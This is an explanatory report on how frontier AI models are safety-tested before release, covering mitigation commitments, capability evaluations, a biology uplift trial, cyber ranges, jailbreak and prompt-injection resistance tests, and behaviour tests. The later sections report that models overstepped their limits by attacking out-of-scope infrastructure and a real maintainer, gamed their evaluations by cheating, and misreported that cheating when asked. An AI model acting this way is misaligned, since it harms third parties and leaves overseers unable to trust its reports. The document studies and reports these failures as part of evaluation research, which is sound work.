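# Safety Testing of Frontier AI Models Before Release, and When Results Require Mitigation

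## What safety testing before release is, and where the duty to mitigate came from

Pre-release safety testing means examining a new AI model for dangerous abilities and tendencies before customers or the public can use it. The companies that build the most capable models do most of this testing themselves, with some help from outside evaluators and government institutes. Since 2023, many of them have also promised, in varying terms, to act on the results by adding protections, delaying the release or, in the worst case, cancelling it. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn such promises into law. Much of the difficulty is in deciding how far the risk must fall before a model may be released, because a duty to reduce a catastrophic risk and a duty to eliminate it can lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

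### Frontier models and the harms in question

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its day, so the models that qualify change with each generation. In July 2023, the US government obtained a first set of safety promises from developers. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which set out those promises, covered only models more powerful overall than every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Several laws instead use a fixed threshold and cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

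The tests assess catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from one event. Several US texts set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found three recurring routes to such an event: help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. Fewer companies cover a fourth route, loss of control.

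The concern about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could give an untrained person advice that until now only an expert could give. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule this out, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The concern about cyberattacks is that attackers could use models to find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The same report cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Restricting this skill is difficult because defenders want it as much as attackers do.

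Automated AI research is on the list because a model that does the work of expert researchers could speed up the arrival of every other dangerous capability and leave less time to prepare safeguards, even though the research itself harms nobody directly. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This can happen without a malicious user, so a developer who studies only what criminals might do with a model would miss the risk.

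### From a named threat to a release decision

The process has six steps: name a threat, test for it, judge the result, mitigate, judge the risk that remains, and decide on release. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked through a case that can illustrate every step.

The threat is that a model acts as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, greatly increasing the number of people who could make and release them. This is more precise than "AI might be dangerous" because it specifies who would do the harm, what they lack today and what the model would supply.

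In an ideal test, capable people with no relevant background would try to produce a particular weapon. One group would have basic equipment, search engines, textbooks and the model, and a control group would have the same resources without the model. The difference in their success is called the uplift. The comparison is needed because some of these people might succeed with a textbook alone. Nobody can run this experiment, because it would mean making weapons. Testers instead use substitutes, ranging from laboratory tasks with a harmless organism to written questions on biology. Most substitutes are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be able to replace an expert, but passing them doesn't show that it can.

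This is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do, whether or not it normally would. Testers therefore have to draw out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do when free to choose. In the weapons case, it might check whether the model hides from its testers how much biology it knows.

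Developers judge a test result by comparing it with a threshold set in advance. Karnofsky's threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This is a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which stated mitigations are required. A risk threshold instead limits the probability and size of harm, whatever ability produces it. Because the tests are rough, a prudent developer leaves a buffer and acts when the model seems close to the tripwire.

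Mitigation in this case consists of safeguards on use and safeguards on storage. Safeguards on use include training the model to refuse, monitoring requests, and trying to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Safeguards on storage protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because anyone who obtains them can undo the refusal training. A third kind of test, the safeguard test, is now needed. A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, tries to extract the forbidden advice, and the safeguards pass only if the team cannot get it. The model still has the capability, but the safeguards make a stranger less likely to extract it.

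Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to make a weapon. Five would succeed with search engines and textbooks, fifty with the model without safeguards, and eight with the model as released, with safeguards. The inherent risk, before any mitigation, is fifty, and the residual risk, after mitigation, is eight. The marginal risk, which is what the release adds to a world without the model, is three. Cutting the number from fifty to eight goes a long way toward meeting a duty to reduce the risk. A duty to eliminate the model's contribution would require cutting the eight to five. A duty to eliminate the risk, taken literally, would require zero, which no AI developer can achieve because five of these people would succeed without the model.

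In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model to everyone, restrict access to vetted users, wait for better safeguards, or cancel the release. In real cases, developers don't have a simple count of successes to base this decision on, and much of the argument over testing is about how to decide without one.

### Who does the testing

Developers run most tests themselves because they have the model, the computing power and the staff who know how to bring out the model's full capabilities. They also profit from a release, which is a reason to involve outsiders in the testing.

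METR is one of the best-known private evaluators. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, its policy director, Christopher Painter (2025), says it evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, particularly in AI and automation, and advises on thresholds that should trigger stronger security. Apollo Research, a London group, focuses on how models behave, above all on whether they deceive the people who build and use them.

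The two most important public testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The British government founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and researchers there have tested both models and the safeguards around them. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which makes sense because testers learn little about a model's capabilities if it refuses every question. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*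 (2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with the US government date from 2024 and continue in updated form.

This access has depended on developers' agreement, and they can be slow to provide it after agreeing. Four major developers said at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 that they would open their systems to pre-release testing. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

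### How testing became tied to action

The earliest commitments covered testing but included almost nothing about results. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to internal and external testing before release, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) added eight more companies in September. The full July text lists what testers should examine, including biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

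In that text, the White House also wrote that companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before putting them on the market. The next sentence explains the duty as testing, outside testing, risk assessment and publication of the results. That is less demanding than the quoted words alone, which come close to a duty to eliminate danger. The document sets no threshold, and a company that found its model dangerous, said so and released it anyway would have broken none of the specific promises on testing.

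METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. This is a company document that sets out in advance which capabilities will call for which protections, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. A month later, the British government included this practice among others in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a paper for the companies invited to the Bletchley summit. The paper described nearly the whole process linking test results to mitigation, but did not require companies to follow it. Developers would set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to specific mitigations at each one, reassess the remaining risk once the mitigations were in place, and prepare to pause development or deployment if the mitigations were not ready. They would define thresholds through observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree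 on whether a model had crossed one. The paper acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too young for such observations to catch every risk reliably, and suggested that developers also consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings.

The UK government paper offered one example of how much residual risk a developer may accept, which is risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard borrowed from other industries. A developer following it keeps reducing risk until the burden of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ALARP can require a great deal of mitigation, but it assumes that some risk will remain.

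Karnofsky, who had taken part in the early discussions of 2023, gave the plainest statement of the general idea in the Carnegie Endowment primer of September 2024. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place and will delay deployment or development if necessary to meet that requirement. Such a commitment is politically attractive because people who disagree about AI can both sign it. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities next year expects it to require mitigations soon, while someone who thinks they will never arrive expects it to require little beyond testing. It also gives evaluators a definite question to answer and security teams a date to plan for.

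In Karnofsky's worked example, a developer should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can put the mitigations in place. The mitigations suffice if a determined actor would "reliably fail" to extract the advice and theft of the weights is "highly unlikely". These standards require high confidence, but a developer could meet them with some risk remaining. Karnofsky also acknowledges that any such commitment is wise only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which depends on the weapon.

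By the time the primer appeared, sixteen companies had accepted a version of the idea. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, they signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". In the fourth paragraph, the companies agreed to have processes for continuing to develop and deploy a model only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme, they promised to give up developing or deploying a model altogether if no mitigation could bring its risks under those thresholds.

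This goes well beyond the July 2023 commitments, since a test result can now oblige a company to stop. But the company only has to keep risk below a threshold, and it sets that threshold itself. Governments and other "trusted actors" are to have input, though home governments only "as appropriate", and the company also assesses the residual risk. Two developers with equally dangerous models could therefore both keep the Seoul promise while leaving very different amounts of risk. The governments present seem to have noticed this gap, and the next day they agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the companies' commitment to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it (UK government,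 *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

### How far the frameworks have spread

Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. If-then commitments are a key part of these frameworks. Seventeen Chinese companies made their own safety pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and their commitments led them to apply stronger safeguards as a precaution.

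Compliance with the Seoul commitments has been less consistent. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted published policies from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, all among the original sixteen signatories, are not in METR's count. All twelve policies provide for safeguards on deployment. Nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. METR found neither in Cohere's policy, although Cohere had promised at Seoul to stop in the extreme case.

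Bengio and colleagues call the frameworks' effectiveness at lowering risk uncertain. They note that few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply and that no standardised external audit exists. Frontier safety frameworks also typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, so even a diligent outside auditor would often have no figure for checking a company's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

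## How dangerous capabilities are measured

Before a developer can apply any limit on remaining risk, someone has to find out what the model can do. Dangerous-capability evaluations use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, so their value depends on how well the substitute represents the real task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of frontier developers, describes much of the common practice.

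### From a threat to a task

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what route and with what resources. Experts in the field base it on past attacks and on what they expect models to be able to do soon. The details matter because small changes in them call for different tests. For instance, building a weapon and stealing one require different skills, and a model might help with only one of them.

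The experts then look for a step that stops would-be attackers today, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck. For a novice trying to build a biological weapon, it might be practical laboratory skill. If the model can't get the novice past that step, the attack should stay out of reach however much else the model knows. This argument depends on choosing the right step. If the experts decide that the hard part is thinking up a new biological threat, a model that fails at this could still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. An attacker can also combine two models that each fail the test alone, getting ideas from one and practical details from the other.

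Next, testers need a harmless task that requires the same skill. For example, a novice can grow ordinary human cells instead of a pathogen, and an AI agent can break into a network that the testers built for the purpose.

Capability tests need a human baseline, because a decision-maker can't interpret a score of 60% on a set of virology questions without knowing how virologists score. For biological and chemical weapons, developers can use PhD-level expertise as the baseline. If a novice with the model still performs well below an expert on the key tasks, they take this as evidence that lack of expertise remains a barrier to building such weapons. This assumes that people well below expert level pose little danger, which is a judgement about the threat.

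Good human baselines take a lot of work to collect. The results depend on how much time the experts have, whether they may look things up, and what incentive they have to try hard. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks in one of its cyber suites and used experts' estimates for the rest. In a note on metrics, METR (2026) argues that comparing models with humans makes it easier to generalise to entirely new tasks, but that many such benchmarks stop being useful as models become very good.

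### Removing safeguards and drawing out ability

To estimate a model's inherent risk, developers test versions with weaker refusals and sometimes with extra training in the dangerous subject. The Frontier Model Forum argues that ordinary safety training hides abilities that even poorly resourced attackers can unlock with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals) or a little further training.

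A willing model may still fail because its testers stopped it too soon. Testers usually cap how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it may use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), working mainly at AISI, measured how these caps affect results. They ran up to twelve models from 2025 and 2026 on seven sets of tasks. They allowed much larger token budgets than usual on most sets, had the models summarise earlier work when their memory filled up, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

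The effect of a larger token budget varied greatly by subject. On very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million added about 12 percentage points on average. The gain was similar on a set of expert questions from many disciplines when the budget rose from 64,000 tokens to five million. On two sets of software tasks, for which testers already allow large budgets, raising them further added about one point or less, and on medical questions the gain was negligible. At the other extreme, all ten models that attempted a suite of 71 short hacking tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

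Feedback also affected scores on the expert questions. Repeated submission raised them by 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they were not. Attackers differ in how much feedback they get. A hacker can often see at once whether an intrusion has worked, but a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that something went wrong. A fair test should give the model the same feedback that the attacker would have under the threat model.

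Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore understate ability by more with each generation of models. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and treat their results as a lower bound on what a determined user could get the models to do.

The amount of effort testers need depends on the attacker they are considering. Testing with a large budget indicates what a well-resourced group could do, and with a small budget, what almost anyone could do. The Frontier Model Forum also advises leaving a margin, since users find better prompts and tools after a release and may, months later, bring out abilities that testers couldn't.

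The final step is scoring, which involves some choices that are easy to overlook. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful once any of its answers was right, then plotted the share of successful runs against the tokens spent. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most sets of tasks, partly because models sometimes found a right answer and later abandoned it. The stricter count is probably more accurate for an attacker who can't tell which answer is right. METR considers a raw score adequate when extra spending barely changes it, but wants a measure that accounts for spending when extra spending raises the score a lot.

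Testers also have to decide whether to give credit for partial progress, and they have to check how the model succeeded. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a recorded success may not demonstrate the skill the task was meant to measure. Some developers set the scoring rules in writing before a test starts, which makes it harder to adjust them to suit the result. The drawback is that testers often find flaws in an evaluation only while it is running.

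### Four kinds of test

Automated question sets are the cheapest method. The questions typically cover biology research, cybersecurity and weapons-related knowledge, and a computer can mark the answers. They work best for comparing models. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology than an older model that its developer judged safe to release, the developer can usually skip further biology tests. A high score is harder to interpret. The model may have seen the questions in training, and a model that knows the answers may still not be able to help someone carry out the work. Once the best models all score close to 100%, the questions no longer distinguish between them.

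Long agent tasks give the model a goal and tools but not the steps, so they test whether it can sustain a plan and recover from mistakes. They are cheap to run once experts have built the environment. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run of a simulated network attack at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

In expert red teaming, specialists question the model and follow up on whatever looks promising. This method allows deeper exploration of a complicated scenario than a fixed list of questions does, but the result depends on which specialists take part and how much time they have. A controlled human trial is the only one of the four methods that measures uplift directly.

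| Method | Time and cost | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Automated question sets | Days, mostly of computing | What the model knows, and how it compares with earlier models |
| Long agent tasks | Tens of dollars a run for some models, after experts build the environment | Whether the model can carry out a long chain of actions alone |
| Expert red teaming | Specialists' time, often over days or weeks | How far a skilled person can get with the model in a particular scenario |
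| Controlled human trials | Months, with many paid participants and a laboratory for biology | Whether people succeed more often with the model than without it |

Developers tend to start with the methods that take the least work. Quick comparisons clear the weaker models, and those near a threshold go on to tests of specific bottlenecks, which take from a few days to a couple of weeks. A model wrongly cleared by a quick comparison never reaches the longer tests. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may therefore send more models forward than strictly necessary, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an extra test.

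Human trials are expensive, so the Forum suggests running them periodically to learn about the general level of risk, rather than before every release. The trials also leave out some of the difficulties an attacker would face, because participants are given a clear goal, a working laboratory and the materials.

### The largest trial with novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that biologists use to carry genes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority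 over the design.

An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available to the AI group partway through. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, but no laboratory training beyond safety. Participants received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

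The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical.

With so few successes, the effect of the models can't be estimated precisely. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Taking the internet group's rate as given, that range runs from about one success among the 77 people with AI to about thirteen. The models might have hindered novices or more than doubled the number who finished.

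Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed, about 14 (18.8%) in the internet group and about 31 (40.4%) in the AI group. They calculate that, at the success rate they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which would have meant 9 or 10 successes in the AI group. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have meant about 13.

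Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days earlier. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across the last four of the five tasks, and the AI group reached 21 of them at a higher rate than the internet group.

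Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is roughly 86%. The estimate deserves less weight than a measure registered in advance. It also applies to one typical task, not to how much AI would help someone complete a weapon.

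The models available that summer were already outperforming experts on several written biology tests. In the laboratory, however, they often supplied wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice may not know enough to notice. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. High scores on written tests are therefore weak evidence that a novice using the models can do the laboratory work.

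The trial may overstate the help available to a criminal, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and separated the work into simplified tasks. It may also understate the danger, because many participants used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The result is therefore not proof of safety, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

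The trial doesn't rule out meaningful help to novices, but it makes an effect above about 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely. The newest model in the trial dates from August 2025, so the figures can't be applied to 2026 models.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Cyber tests can come closer to the real activity, because testers can build a network and let the model attack it. One of the two types of test AISI uses is a short task in which the model finds and exploits one weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. These tasks range from those suited to people with a technical background but little security experience to expert tasks, which typically require more than ten years in the field. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of the expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.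 No model had completed any of them before April 2025.

Real attacks require many such steps in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks with a planned route through them. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

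| Model | Complete attacks | Average progress, out of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The two Mythos Preview results come from earlier and later versions of the same product. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one could therefore miss a substantial gain in capability. The later version also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed that range after getting stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could attack the industrial equipment. Testers therefore need to know where a model stopped as well as whether it finished.

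By the summer of 2026, more than one or two models could carry out a complete attack. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had already solved the range. The two best succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes had disabled the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. They left Kimi K3's own safeguards in place, but these did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

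Kimi K3 averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6, but it completed the attack once and Opus 4.6 never did. An occasional complete success may matter more than the average when judging danger, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds three times in ten would succeed at least once in four independent attempts about 76% of the time. This assumes that failures have no consequences for the attacker, which is true on the range, but in a real company a failed attempt might alert someone.

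The range is also easier than many real targets because it has no defenders or defensive software, and its builders deliberately included an attack route. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has been given access, but can't be sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defences to future ranges, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

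The institute's short tasks are already becoming too easy for models. To compare models over time, AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend.

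These figures come from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens per task, a small fraction of what models may use on the range. AISI keeps the cap because success rates without it are too high for the calculation to work. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which AISI expects to take an expert at least eight hours. The cap keeps the trend line consistent, but a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous needs the uncapped result.

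### Tests for automated AI research

Automated AI research needs a different kind of test because the concern is the pace of progress, and there may be no attacker. The labour of skilled researchers limits that pace, so testers give models parts of that work, such as writing a more efficient algorithm, and score the results against those of human experts on the same problem. METR's RE-Bench is a set of such research engineering tasks. AISI uses simplified AI research tasks as one of three groups in its autonomy tests.

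Success on such tasks doesn't show how much faster a whole laboratory would make progress, which is what the threat model is about. Anthropic's test for this danger is therefore a sustained twofold speed-up of research. The speed-up must be sustained because a single lucky discovery could double one month's progress without changing the next month's.

A model can score highly on individual tasks and still speed up a whole project much less. Suppose that a model can do half of the work in a research project, measured by time, ten times as fast as people do. The project then takes 55% of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even if the model did its half instantly, the speed-up would only be two, because the other half, such as waiting for long training runs to finish, would take as long as before. For a larger gain, the model would have to take over more kinds of work or shorten the waiting.

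It is hard to measure directly how much AI speeds up a company's AI research, because the company can't run a second copy of itself without AI for comparison. Evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence, such as task scores, researchers' own estimates of the time they save, and the rate at which successive models improve. Each can mislead. For example, researchers may misjudge how much time they save, and models may improve faster because the company bought more computing power.

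## How safeguards and model behaviour are tested

Capability tests usually measure what a model can do without the safeguards that are active when customers use it. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened security and no planted attack route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

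These scores alone are not enough to judge whether either model should be on sale. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

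The danger a model poses depends partly on how hard it is for a criminal who buys access to get past its safeguards, which is what safeguard tests examine. It also depends on what the model does when nobody asks for anything harmful. Behaviour tests examine this, because a model may try to complete an honest customer's task by attacking someone.

### The parts of a safeguard test

The result of a safeguard test depends heavily on which attacker the red team imitates. Safeguards that block attacks a novice copied from the internet may fail within minutes against an expert who invents new ones. AISI uses experts, and expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

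The team also has to decide whether to attack the model alone or the whole product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the main model alone, without the classifiers that screen requests and answers in the finished product. Such tests show how well refusal training works, but they understate the protection an attacker would face in the finished product. Tests of the whole product can miss poor refusal training, because a strong classifier can block attacks even when the model itself would comply with almost any request.

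The simplest measure is the share of attacks that succeed, which depends on the choice of attacks. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, so comparing Astra with those models exaggerates the improvement. To check whether Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model not used in Astra's training.

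A low attack success rate per attempt can also give false reassurance when an attacker can keep trying. In some of its tests, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. Repeated attempts can also greatly increase the chance that a prompt injection attack succeeds. In these attacks, an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that resistance to them rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 98% at the old rate and 19% at the new one. Over 1,000 attempts, the probability at the new rate would be 88%.

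Testers can instead record how many hours an expert needs to find an attack that works. This is easier to relate to a threat model because it indicates how much skill and patience an attacker needs. But it measures only the time to the first success. Once someone publishes a working attack, others can copy it in minutes until the developer fixes the weakness, so the developer also needs to know how quickly it can find and fix such weaknesses.

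### How much effort the attacks take

AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests. By December 2025, its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Safeguards alone would not have been enough for any of these systems to meet a duty to eliminate misuse.

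AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that safeguards against requests for help with biological misuse had become much harder to break. An expert broke the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which AISI describes as roughly 40 times the effort. AISI attributes this kind of progress to extra layers of protection and to faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks.

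This comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. It also measures whether the model complied, and a compliant answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said that jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of an open-weight model can switch off any added classifier, and its developer can't repair copies that others already have.

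More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In AISI's analysis of data from a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The developer's investment in defences seemed to matter much more. Resistance can even fall between versions of a product, so a developer can't carry over a safeguard result from one version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's newsletter review of a later system card, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the two models' refusals "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

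In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours experts need to break a system is therefore a weaker measure of its safety, because an attacker with a good automated tool may need little expertise and mostly pays for computing. Later testers will have to report which tools the red team had as well as how long it worked.

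For open-weight models, developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models without removing much else, but that further training might undo it.

AISI argues that safeguards give governments and companies time to prepare. Developing a model with a given dangerous capability becomes cheaper every year, so eventually someone will offer one without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most capable systems delay that point.

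### How a behaviour test works

In a behaviour test, testers give the model a realistic task that it could complete by doing more than its instructions allow, and count how often it does so. They must not suggest this to the model, because they would then be measuring obedience.

OpenAI built one such test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It chose extremely hard hacking problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a part of the test infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI ran two models without its cyber safeguards. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that part of the infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it legitimately solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

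Testers count models' actions because models' own accounts of their behaviour are unreliable. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably report this when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared what Anthropic's Mythos 5 said with what it did. They took the record of an AISI evaluation in which the model had attacked a real software maintainer, and restarted the evaluation in a simulation from just before the attack. They then edited the model's working notes to make it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every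 run they observed, even after 16 edits. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when they added an explicit instruction not to attack to the notes.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people, so a test made up only of questions would have missed the problem.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises

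AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra for unrequested supply-chain attacks before its public release. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) placed the model in simulated hacking exercises with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Each exercise specified what the model was allowed to attack. In the simulated scenario, earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the network and the people on it, so nothing Astra did reached a real system.

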